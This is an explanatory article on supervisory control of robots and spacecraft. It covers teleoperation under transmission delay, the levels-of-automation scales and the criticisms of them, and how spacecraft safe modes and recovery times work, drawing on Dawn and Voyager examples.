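# Supervisory control and the division of decisions between robots and human operators

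## What supervisory control of a robot is

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits for a machine, monitors its work and steps in when something needs changing. The machine does the work using its own sensors, computer and motors. Engineers run Mars rovers and many undersea vehicles this way, and people who oversee autopilots, power stations and automated factories do a similar job. The designers of such a system must settle which decisions the machine may make alone and which must wait for a person. For decades, these machines, especially spacecraft, usually followed stored commands and decided alone mainly in emergencies, by entering a safe mode, a preset protective state in which they waited for instructions. Many robots now have more authority to make decisions alone.

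### The loop, and where a person can stand in it

A robot works in a loop of perceiving, deciding and acting. For example, a battery-powered underwater robot is inspecting a pipeline on the seabed, and its sonar shows the pipe slightly to the left. Its computer chooses a slight left turn, and its thrusters turn the vehicle. The next sonar reading shows whether the turn was enough, and the cycle repeats. Engineers say that the person or computer that connects the measurement to the correction "closes the loop".

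The operator of this robot could steer it with a joystick while watching its video. This is teleoperation, in which she makes the decisions and the robot supplies only cameras and thrusters. She could instead be *in the loop*, where the computer proposes each action and carries it out only if she approves. If she is *on the loop*, the robot acts without waiting for her approval while she watches, and it continues unless she stops or redirects it. If she is *out of the loop*, she has no part in the decision, either because she is not watching or because there is too little time for her to react.

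These labels describe individual decisions better than whole robots. The same operator may be out of the loop for thruster speeds, on the loop for the route, and in the loop for any action that touches the pipe.

The term "supervisory control" is also used in different ways. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) puts it at one end of a range, with direct control at the other end and shared control, in which person and machine act on the same motion at the same time, in between. *Telesystems* (Murphy, 2019), a set of textbook slides, applies the term to nearly the whole range, from steering an out-of-sight robot by hand to full autonomy. The narrower sense is more useful because it limits the term to cases in which the machine closes a control loop itself.

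### Why steering fails when signals are slow

The earliest remote handling involved no delay. In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory, built arms for handling radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. Operators controlled the first ones with on-off switches, which was slow and awkward, as Niemeyer and colleagues recount, so Goertz linked pairs of arms mechanically. When the operator moved one arm, the other copied it, and the operator could feel through the linkage what the far gripper touched.

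Steering of this kind depends on constant small corrections, which are only as accurate as the picture the operator sees. If that picture is three seconds old, she sees the gripper short of its target and keeps pushing after it has arrived. Three seconds later she sees the overshoot and pulls back, again for too long. Trying harder to steer smoothly makes the arm swing more.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the mechanical engineer Thomas Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell measured how people cope with transmission delay. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they had people grasp a small block with a rudimentary gripper that could travel in two directions and close, under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Ferrell's *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965) extended the work to more complex tasks. Most operators adopted the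 same strategy without being told to. They made a short move blind, waited for the picture to catch up, and moved again. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait", and it made their performance under delay predictable from measurements taken without delay.

A gripper with so few motions is far from a useful arm, so Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that had six independent motions. That is about as many as a human arm and hand need to place an object. To produce the delay, Black ran one videotape through two recorders 26.25 inches apart. The tape moved at 7.5 inches a second, so the picture reached the operator 3.5 seconds late. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from hole to hole and fitted a plate over a peg. All three again adopted move-and-wait without being told to. Completion time rose linearly with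 the number of waits, and final positioning, which needs the most precision, took a larger share of the total time than it did without delay. Subjects also found it hard to hold still, since breathing alone could shift the control arm during a wait.

Three subjects is a small sample, but the same habit has appeared repeatedly in other experiments. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes telesurgery experiments with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Participants adopted the habit so readily in early trials that the researchers imposed pacing and a time limit to suppress it.

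The arithmetic behind move-and-wait is simple. Let T₀ be the time a task takes without delay, N the number of waits, d the round-trip delay and r the operator's reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. Then, roughly,

T ≈ T₀ + N × (d + r)

For an invented task that takes 10 seconds by direct control and needs eight waits, the formula gives the following.

| Where the arm is | Round-trip delay | Time for the task |
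|---|---|---|
| Same room | none | 10 seconds |
| Black's laboratory | 3.5 seconds | about 40 seconds |
| The Moon, through a relay satellite | about 6 seconds | about 1 minute |
| Mars, at its average distance | about 25 minutes | about 3 hours 20 minutes |

The Mars figure comes from the speed of light. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, and radio signals travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes, one way. The delay is longer when Mars is farther away. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic's Claude models helped plan two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance the plans had to travel as 362 million kilometres, or about 20 minutes.

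Move-and-wait also requires the robot's surroundings to stay still during the wait. This requirement was not apparent in the laboratory tasks, because a block on a table stays where it is, but a vehicle drifting in a current keeps moving, as does road traffic. A rover moving at only 4 centimetres a second would travel 60 metres before its driver could see a rock and get a "stop" command back to it.

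Delay disrupts touch even more than sight. When a control stick pushes back on the operator's hand to convey the forces on the gripper, a late push moves the hand, which sends an unintended command, and the result returns as another late push. Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that both theory and experiment show that continuous force feedback with a delay makes the system unstable. The German robot arm ROTEX, which flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds, which ruled out force feedback, according to Niemeyer and colleagues. ROKVISS, another German experiment, on the International Space Station from 2004, had a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and its operators on the ground could feel what the arm touched.

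### Moving the fast loop to the robot

Engineering cannot shorten the delay to Mars, but it can reduce N, the number of waits. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a computer-controlled remote unit that would make limited decisions under supervision "from home base". The design splits the work into two loops. In the fast loop, the robot's computer reads its sensors and corrects its motors with no transmission delay. In the slow loop, the operator sends instructions and receives reports. The operator then waits once per instruction instead of once per movement.

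Rover driving follows this pattern. The delay makes "joy-sticking" a rover impossible, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Human drivers have instead studied the terrain, marked a route with points usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan to the rover to execute.

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with supervising people. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, draws this analogy and gives two definitions. In the strict one, a person intermittently sets and adjusts a computer that closes a control loop through its own sensors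 and motors. In the broader one, the computer need only translate a brief command into many detailed ones, or raw data into a readable display, without checking the outcome and correcting it. The two can look the same to the operator, since she sees and acts through the computer in both cases. The difference shows when an underwater robot is following a pipeline that bends where the chart shows it straight. A robot with a closed loop follows the bend, while one that only executes a translated command continues straight and leaves the pipeline.

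Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. Sheridan points out that supervisory control has advantages even when the communication link has no delay, since a gripper that senses a glass slipping can tighten sooner than a distant person could react.

The sea was a closer place than space to test supervisory control. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied underwater work alone. Communication was also slow, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and untethered vehicles usually rely on sound, which travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second. A message and its reply over three kilometres take four seconds, slightly longer than the delay in Black's laboratory. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*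 (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the whole problem, with particular attention to how people supervise partly autonomous systems. Engineers now remember the report mostly for its ten-level scale of automation, which runs from the person deciding everything to the machine deciding everything.

Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, a manipulator system at MIT in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the computer handled the well-defined ones. To remove a nut from a bolt, for example, the operator guided the gripper to the nut and pressed a button. The computer then turned the gripper half a turn and pulled. If the pull met strong resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the computer let go, returned the gripper and turned again. Otherwise, it carried the nut to a box. The operator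 did not have to count the turns and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

### The supervisor's five roles

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five roles: planning, instructing (or teaching) the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. The pipeline robot's supervisor can go through all five.

The operator plans before the robot enters the water. She chooses which five kilometres of pipe to inspect and how much battery to keep for the return. She also weighs the need to pass low for sharp photographs against the risk of hitting something. She then teaches the computer by turning the plan into instructions it can execute. She enters the route, a speed and a height of two metres above the pipe. She also instructs the robot to search for two minutes and then surface if the sonar loses the pipe.

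Once the robot is under way, she monitors it through short status messages. The photographs come back grey because the water is murky, so she lowers the height to a metre and a half. Sheridan and Hennessy count such an adjustment as part of monitoring because the automatic control keeps running. Then she gets a message that the robot has stopped in front of a fishing net draped over the pipe. She intervenes by breaking off the inspection, sending the robot up and around the net, and giving it a new starting point on the far side.

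After recovery, the operator learns from the robot's logs. The robot lost the pipe three times, always where sand had buried it, so next year's plan provides a different sensor for those stretches. Rover teams do the same on a larger scale. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* presents a tool that shows planners why the rover chose one path over the others.

The roles operate on different timescales. Monitoring and adjusting repeat within moments, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning feeds into planning later still. The person's work is intermittent, and more mental than manual or visual. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that the supervisor of a system of any complexity cannot follow every event at once, so she depends on the computer to bring the relevant ones to her attention.

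### What a robot can do and what it may do

A robot's capability is what it can do, and its decision authority is its right to choose an action and carry it out without another party's approval. The pipeline robot might be able to recognise nets reliably and cut through them, but its owners might still require a person to approve every cut. If they drop that rule, the robot gains authority without any change in its capability.

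A supervisor usually authorises many actions at once. In strict supervisory control, Sheridan and Hennessy write, the computer acts on new information with only "blanket authorization" from the supervisor. For example, an instruction to follow a pipe at two metres authorises thousands of small turns that no person will review.

Capability and authority diverge partly because the people who grant authority seldom know the capability exactly. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real merits. An operator who trusts the system too little wastes time checking a machine that works well, or does the job herself. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators sometimes chose to use a computer algorithm for a task despite readily available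 evidence that they were better and faster without it.

The consequences of a mistake matter as much as its likelihood. Anthropic recalls that the Mars rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. A robot that picks a safe path 99 times in 100 is very capable, but whether it may choose without an operator depends on how much damage the one unsafe path could do and who would be responsible.

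Urgency, however, is a reason to give a decision to the machine. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, automatic systems respond first to the most extreme abnormalities, for example by injecting coolant at high pressure, while people manage the less threatening failures entirely. The first response to an extreme fault cannot wait, but it is simple and engineers can specify it in advance. A milder, more unusual fault leaves time for judgement, and the criteria for good judgement are hard to program.

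Losing contact can force people to let a robot act without them. If the sound link to the pipeline robot breaks in a strong current, the robot will hold its position, surface or drift, and each of these carries a risk. Its owners can only choose before launch which of the three it will do, even if they are not yet confident in the robot.

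## How decisions are divided between operator and robot

Designers give a robot authority by going through its decisions and choosing whether the robot or the operator makes each one. They have used lists and scales for this since the early 1950s. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued about these tools for almost as long, and some advise engineers to stop using them.

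### What people and machines each do better

The oldest of these tools comes from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists planned research for a future control system. They had to predict what people would do in it, and the possibilities ranged from fully automatic control to human controllers with better displays. To narrow these down, they compared people with the machines of the day.

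| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Routine, repetitive work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then wiping it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
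| Judgement | |

Some of these comparisons were based on measurements. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin, far longer than an autopilot would. Fitts admitted that other comparisons were little better than informed opinion.

A designer uses the list by giving each function to whichever performs it better, the human or the machine. On the pipeline robot, the computer would hold the robot's height above the pipe, and the operator would judge whether a dark patch in a photograph is damage or weed. These allocations go out of date as machines improve. Fitts warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and machine-learning systems now recognise patterns and generalise from examples, which the list reserved for people.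 The list also covers only capability, so it gives no guidance on who should have authority.

Giving machines all the tasks they do better can also leave people with little to do except watch the machines, and Fitts considered people poor monitors who grow bored and inattentive. He recommended having machines monitor people instead. For example, a machine could prevent an air traffic controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

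In 1962 the list's editor wrote that making a list had been a trap. Engineers kept using the list, often in altered form. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a version that assesses people and machines on eight attributes, such as speed and consistency.

### Ten levels, from advice to full control

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale describes how much say the operator keeps over a decision. The original table is three pages long, and most engineers know a condensed version.

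| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Choose |
| 4 | Suggests one | Take the suggestion or leave it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person objects | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learn of it afterwards |
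| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Wait for a report that may not come |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Suppose the pipeline robot can cut through fishing nets. At level 5, it shows the operator the planned cut and waits for her approval, however long she takes. At level 6, it announces the cut and makes it 30 seconds later unless she objects. The robot therefore treats her silence as refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6. This difference matters most when the sound link breaks, because the level 5 robot then leaves the net alone while the level 6 robot cuts it.

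A veto only works if the robot waits long enough for its announcement to reach the operator, for her to judge it, and for her answer to get back. If the round trip takes 4 seconds and she needs 10 seconds to study the photograph, she has no veto in practice when the robot waits less than 14 seconds. A rover on Mars, with signals taking 20 minutes each way, would have to wait more than 40 minutes.

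At level 7 the operator can no longer veto the cut, and she learns of it only after the robot has made it. She may still be able to stop a long action partway, such as a two-hour survey, but she cannot undo a cut. From level 7 to level 9 the robot's authority over the cut stays the same and the operator is told less, so a higher level does not always mean more authority for the robot.

### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

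The ten levels mostly describe how an action is chosen, but a robot must first gather information about its surroundings and interpret it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

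A sidewalk delivery robot, for example, may have to cross a road without traffic lights. Its designers could have a remote operator approve every crossing or let the robot decide.

| Stage | Operator approves | Robot decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The robot scans the road, and the operator can turn a camera to look for herself | The robot scans the road |
| Analysing it | The robot estimates when each vehicle will arrive, and the operator judges whether a slowing driver is giving way | The robot does both |
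| Choosing | The robot proposes to cross and waits for approval (level 5) | The robot chooses when to cross and reports afterwards (level 7) |
| Acting | The robot drives across and brakes if a vehicle comes too close | The same |

The last row is the same in both designs because the operator's video arrives late. A gap in traffic that looked safe when she approved the crossing may have closed by the time the robot is in the road, so the robot needs authority to brake without asking her. Even the more cautious design therefore combines level 5 for starting to cross with level 7 for braking.

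To choose between such designs, Parasuraman and colleagues look first at the effects on the operator: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), complacency (failing to check a machine that usually works), and loss of skill. Secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action could do.

Some invented figures show how the criteria can conflict. If the robot crosses 20 roads an hour and each approval takes 15 seconds, the operator spends five minutes an hour on approvals for that one robot. Letting the robot decide saves her this time, but she then knows less about the road if the robot gets stuck halfway across. If the robot misjudges one gap in 10,000 and makes 200 crossings a day, it makes such a mistake about once every 50 days, and a fleet of 100 makes about two a day. The fleet's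 owners would need to know how many of these mistakes the robots' brakes would catch, and how many a hurried operator would have approved anyway. The model helps designers identify these questions, but it has no common unit for weighing an operator's time against the risk of a collision.

Cummings offers a more direct rule for finding tasks that a machine could take over. It builds on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Keeping an aircraft level is skill-based, a practised response to a visible error. Looking up and following the procedure for an engine warning light is rule-based. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out a plan when no procedure quite fits. Cummings adds expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under very different conditions. Skills are the easiest to automate, provided that uncertainty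 is low and the sensors are reliable. Self-driving mine trucks meet these conditions so well that engineers have to program some variation into their routes to keep the trucks from wearing ruts in the road.

When an airliner lost its engines over New York in 2009, the captain made the knowledge-based decision to come down on the Hudson River rather than try for an airport. Meanwhile, the flight computer trimmed the aircraft and calculated the best gliding speed, which pilots find hard to hold. Cummings takes this division of work as a case for collaboration between human and computer.

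### Scales for robots, spacecraft and surgery

Later scales keep the numbered levels but adapt them to particular machines. Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published one for robots in 2014. For each of its ten levels, a table shows whether the person, the robot or both carry out the sensing, planning and acting stages.

*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six levels of autonomy for satellites. A level 0 spacecraft can decide only to enter safe mode, and people on the ground do everything else. At level 1 it also keeps the ground informed of its condition and surroundings. At level 2 it predicts risks and plans responses, but operators must start any action. At level 3 it may deal with faults and risks without approval, but it still submits mission plans for approval. At level 4 it also carries out mission plans without approval and reports what it did.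 At level 5 it sets the mission's parameters and reports on request.

At level 3, the spacecraft has authority to protect itself, while people keep authority over the mission. This division cannot be described by a single number on the older ten-level scale, because the same spacecraft would be at level 7 or higher for a failing battery and at level 5 for a new observation target. The order of the steps also extends the old practice of safe modes, since self-protection is the first task the spacecraft may handle alone.

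People can also hand over decisions to software on the ground. Baker and Phillips's *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) adds a separate six-level table for ground stations. Software at a ground station could plan a satellite's work and send the commands with little human involvement, even if the satellite were at level 0. The satellite's level therefore shows what it decides on board, but not whether a person or another computer decides the rest.

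For surgical robots, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels, from a surgeon who does everything to a robot that performs the whole operation. At the middle levels, the surgeon hands over single tasks or, one level higher, chooses among plans that the robot proposes. Baker and Phillips note that the scale distinguishes its levels by who acts and who decides. A robot can act without deciding anything. In 2014, Cummings described even the most advanced robotic surgery as teleoperation, in which a machine holds the instruments and the surgeon makes every decision. Cummings attributed this to sensors that were not reliable enough to close the control loop the way an autopilot's sensors do.

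Level numbers are not comparable across scales. At level 4 of the ten-level scale, the computer suggests one option and leaves the rest to the person, while a level 4 spacecraft carries out whole plans and reports afterwards. Baker and Phillips list several scales for space engineers alone, with four levels from the European Space Agency, seven from NASA for navigation, and nine from another group for clusters of small satellites.

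### Objections to lists and levels

In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, criticized the thinking behind Fitts's list. They argued that a new machine changes the work around it and creates new tasks, such as setting it up, interpreting its reports and noticing when its assessment of the situation is wrong. The list encourages designers to treat a machine as a substitute that takes over one function and leaves the rest of the work unchanged, which Dekker and Woods regard as a myth. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work together instead of who does what.

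When designers let the delivery robot decide for itself, for example, the operator no longer has to approve its decisions, but she gains a task that the table of four stages leaves out. When the robot stops in the middle of the road and calls her, she has to understand a crossing she was not watching.

Dekker and Woods are right that a designer can fill in an allocation table and still miss the new work that automation creates. Fitts and Parasuraman and colleagues had already seen much of this problem. Fitts warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot could lose the skill of flying by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes human activity and can create new demands for coordination, so they put its effects on people first among their criteria. But even with good coordination, someone must still decide whether the robot may enter the road without approval.

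The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar conclusion from practice. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. The Board also found that the armed forces were making too little use of proven autonomous abilities, such as automatic landing and automatic return after a lost radio link.

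The Board's main complaint was that levels direct attention to the computer and away from the team of computer and operator. A vehicle also performs many functions at once, each of which can have a different division of labour, so assigning one level to a whole mission is misleading. The Board thought that Sheridan had meant his levels to describe who was doing what at a given moment, and that planners had misread them as a series of development milestones. A team that builds towards the next level adds functions to the machine and neglects the displays that let an operator check what the machine is doing. According to the Board, the resulting designs fail when conditions change, and extra staff have to fill the gaps.

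The Board's staffing figures come from drones. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85, around the clock, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol. These figures show that an "unmanned" aircraft can need many people, but they are weaker evidence against levels, because the Board itself attributes the strain to demand beyond what the system's designers had planned for.

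The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways instead of using levels. The first is by rank, because a vehicle's operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions and could each hand some of them to a computer. The second is by time, since the best division of labour at take-off may be wrong during the patrol or the landing. The third is by five trade-offs, including one between performing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises, and another between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer fits. This framework covers much more than a scale does, but it doesn't specify when a robot should need the operator's approval and when the operator should only have a veto.

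Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed a fuller alternative called coactive design. It starts from interdependence, the ways the person and the robot need or could use each other's help. Designers break a job into small tasks and work out who could do each one and who could help. To make that help possible, they design the system so that the person and the robot can each observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it.

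Suppose a van stops at the crossing and its driver waves the delivery robot on. The robot detects the van but cannot interpret the wave. A remote operator can help if the robot sends her a clear view of the driver, shows her the path it intends to take and has a way to receive the message "he is letting you pass". One robot at level 5 could offer all of this, while another could offer only a button marked "approve". The scale would rate them the same, although only the first would give its operator what she needs to make a good decision.

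Coactive design takes more work than picking a level, because the number of possible ways to help grows with every task and participant. Unlike the scales, it also doesn't specify who has final authority. If the operator sees someone wave but the robot calculates that the van is still moving, the designers need to have decided whose judgment prevails and what happens if the link fails before either can respond.

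### Where the scales still help

Cummings defends levels of automation by arguing that their inventors never meant them as rigid design criteria, and that they have helped engineers with little training in human behaviour to picture the range of possible designs and discuss competing ones. Other defenders wanted to move away from all-or-nothing automation. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved and so improve the combined performance of person and machine.

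In 2018, David Kaber partly retreated from the stronger claim that a level of automation can predict how well people will perform. Models that treat the operator mainly as an information processor may not describe how people behave in complex systems, so their predictions often don't match what researchers observe in real work. Kaber proposed widening the models to include other influences and studying the problems that designers face in real operating environments. In a reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of his critical review of the evidence.

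The scales are therefore most reliable for describing authority over one named decision at one time. "Level 5 for entering the road, level 7 for braking" gives an engineer a clear instruction and an inspector a claim to test, whereas "a level 5 robot" leaves out which decision the number refers to. A single number may still be enough for a general audience, and Baker and Phillips offer their spacecraft levels partly for explaining satellites to lawmakers and the public. But such a number does not measure safety, and a higher level is not necessarily an improvement.

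Designers still have little guidance on which level of automation to choose. In a report on automation that adjusts its role during a task, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found relatively few guidelines for allocating functions. One recent approach is to define each level exactly and test it by computation. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) treats a level as the set of actions the machine may take. In a driver-assistance system, one level might allow only a warning sound, and a higher level might also allow emergency braking.

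Their software then treats driving as a game between the machine and the driver. It searches for a strategy that keeps the car out of every unsafe state, whatever the driver does within the limits of a driver model. If no such strategy exists, the designers can give the machine more actions or a more detailed driver model. The method has so far handled only a simplified driving scenario. The driver model is also coarse, and the software learned it from a simulation of human thinking, so a strategy that always wins the game could still fail with a real driver.

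## Safe modes that stop the robot and wait for people

When something breaks on a spacecraft, the people who could repair it are often out of contact, so the craft enters safe mode and waits for them. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, by Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, gives the usual definition of safe mode, in which the craft switches off non-essential equipment and holds an orientation that keeps it powered, at a stable temperature and able to receive commands.

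### From a fault to a waiting spacecraft

Safe mode starts with a fault monitor, which compares a measurement with a limit. Cancro (2010), in *APL Spacecraft Autonomy*, describes the monitors that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built into its probes. On ACE, a solar observatory launched in 1997, they were if-then rules. A rule might switch off the gyroscope unit if it draws more than 14 watts for five readings in a row. Requiring several readings keeps a single bad one from triggering the response. On later craft the rules also had priorities, so the response to a serious fault could interrupt the response to a minor one.

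Robots usually respond to a fault in stages, starting with the mildest. NASA's Dawn probe, which used ion engines to fly to the dwarf planet Ceres, went through several stages in September 2014, according to an account in *Dawn Journal* by the mission's chief engineer (Rayman, 2014). A burst of radiation disabled a circuit that moved the engine's xenon valves. Gas pressure fell for more than an hour, and when it reached the lower limit, the engine's control unit shut the engine down and alerted the main computer. The computer halted other activities and turned the main antenna towards Earth.

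After a nearly identical radiation strike in 2011, the ground team had Dawn working again within hours. This time the radiation had probably also disrupted the probe's orientation control. Dawn drifted off its aim at a tenth the speed of a clock's hour hand. An onboard system that monitored the whole craft detected the error and triggered a deeper safe mode, in which Dawn pointed at the Sun and transmitted a wide, weak signal through a small antenna.

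Simple light sensors can find the Sun even when the craft's orientation is unknown, and sunlight on the panels keeps the battery charged. If power still runs short, the craft starts turning off equipment. In *Self-Aid in Space*, an article for the US Air Force Safety Center, Braun (2016) recommends starting with the instruments, the secondary transmitters and any heaters the craft can survive without. The craft may have to risk ruining an instrument to survive. The command receiver stays on throughout, because operators cannot repair a satellite that can't receive their commands.

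The receiver may have failed, which on board looks the same as Earth sending nothing. Engineers therefore add a command-loss timer, a countdown that restarts each time a valid command arrives. If it reaches zero, the craft's software treats the lack of commands as an onboard fault and tries the spare receivers and antennas. In April 1978 the timer on Voyager 2 ran out because controllers had neglected to send anything for a week. The probe switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty, and the main receiver failed permanently soon after the probe switched back to it. Voyager 2 has depended on the damaged backup ever since, and controllers have to calculate the exact frequency it can pick up.

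Recovery is up to the ground staff. Dawn's small antenna sent data about a thousand times more slowly than a dial-up modem, and the team had to wait 53 minutes to see the result of each command. By late Friday, the day after the fault, they were ready to bring the probe out of safe mode, but the data showed that its pointing software was still malfunctioning. On Saturday, with no quick fixes left, they decided to reboot the main computer, which would put the probe into an even deeper safe mode and lengthen the recovery. The reboot worked, though the team needed another 12 hours to be sure. Dawn resumed thrusting on Monday, having missed about 95 hours of thrust.

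### Why engineers allowed machines to decide this much

Safe mode requires very little judgement from the robot. The monitor has to detect that a measurement is out of bounds, but nothing on board has to work out why. Dawn's computer never identified the pointing fault, but the probe was stable facing the Sun because safe mode did not use the faulty part of the software. The operators on the ground had no firm diagnosis either when they ordered the reboot.

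A wrong decision to enter safe mode also usually does little harm, because people can reverse it, whereas a wrong repair might be irreversible. Braun argues that once a satellite has begun shedding loads, it should abandon all automatic recovery and turn nothing back on until ground controllers command it. No recovery software can anticipate every contingency, and the software may itself contain bugs. Braun would even run the basic protective functions in hardware, so that they still work when the onboard computer is off. In the article, first published in 2010, Braun concedes that the ban on self-repair was controversial, because some satellites could already diagnose and fix minor problems.

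Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe (2021), in *Autonomy for Space Robots*, set out the wider case for leaving decisions to people: too many different things can go wrong for a machine to reason about them all, teams on the ground have more expertise and computing power, and signals take only hours to cross the solar system. They find this argument reasonable, but note that it depends on people being able to predict what their commands will do and on the craft having enough power, time and contact with Earth to wait for them. A probe in orbit often meets both conditions, but a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa might meet neither, because it would have a short life and would be digging into unfamiliar ground.

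Safe mode is simple in principle, but the number of rules that trigger it grew. Cancro counts 64 on ACE and 259 on CONTOUR, a comet probe launched in 2002. The Mercury probe MESSENGER had 208, but each contained about four times as many terms as CONTOUR's, and Cancro estimates that the system was about 3.5 times as complex. Rules that are easy to understand individually can still interact badly. Testing also became slow. On the STEREO solar mission, checking 66 requirements for the autonomy system took 12 months, at about 14 staff hours per requirement.

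### How often spacecraft stop, and for how long

Travis Imken of JPL and colleagues compiled the main database of safe modes. It holds 240 events from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which launched in 1989. Pujari and colleagues later refitted the data with Weibull distributions, which engineers often use for failure times. The probability that a wait has ended by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/θ)^β)

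The scale θ is the time by which about 63% of waits have ended. If the shape β is below 1, an event becomes less likely the longer the craft has gone without one, and if β is above 1, it becomes more likely. The last three rows of this table follow from the fitted values.

| | Time between safe modes | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Shape β | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Scale θ | 228 days | 59 hours |
| Median | about 149 days | about 43 hours |
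| Mean | about 245 days | about 56 hours |
| Chance that the wait has ended | 80% within 400 days | 71.5% within 72 hours |

A typical craft in the database therefore entered safe mode about every eight months and took two or three days to recover. The shape parameter of 0.87 suggests that a craft that has just been in safe mode is somewhat more likely to enter it again soon. However, the fit treats all 21 spacecraft as one population, and mixing reliable craft with trouble-prone ones would produce the same pattern even if each craft's risk were constant.

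The single curve for recovery times also understates how often long outages occur. Pujari and colleagues found that a mixture of two distributions fits better, with about 5% of recoveries clustered around nine days. Under the mixture, about one recovery in 17 lasts more than a week, compared with roughly one in 27 under the single curve. The difference matters to designers deciding how much spare time a mission needs.

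Part of the wait passes before anyone knows about the fault. Pujari and colleagues simulated a Mars orbiter and assumed that ground controllers would contact it every three days. A fault at a random moment would go unnoticed for a day and a half on average, even if the repair took only an hour.

### What four lost days cost Dawn

A spacecraft that is coasting may lose only some observations during a few days in safe mode. Safe mode is more disruptive for a craft that uses electric propulsion. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, explains that electric engines push so weakly that they may have to run for weeks or months at a time, so a safe mode is likely to interrupt them. Dawn had more than 15 such interruptions, according to *MASTO* (2026), a paper on planning flight paths that allow for them.

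The interruption of September 2014 came in a year when Dawn's path was especially sensitive to lost thrust. The navigators had long known this and had arranged extra radio checks to catch any stoppage early. JPL's *Dawn Operating Normally After Safe Mode Triggered* (2014), published the day after thrusting resumed, reported an expected delay of about a month in reaching orbit. The navigators then designed a different approach. Rayman reported in a later journal entry that Ceres's gravity would capture the probe on 6 March 2015, only half a day later than planned before the fault. But the probe would start in a larger orbit and would not descend to its first orbit for scientific observations until 23 April, 26 days late. Each day of lost thrust therefore delayed those observations by almost a week. The mission could absorb the delay, partly because the team had spent the year making the arrival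 date several weeks earlier.

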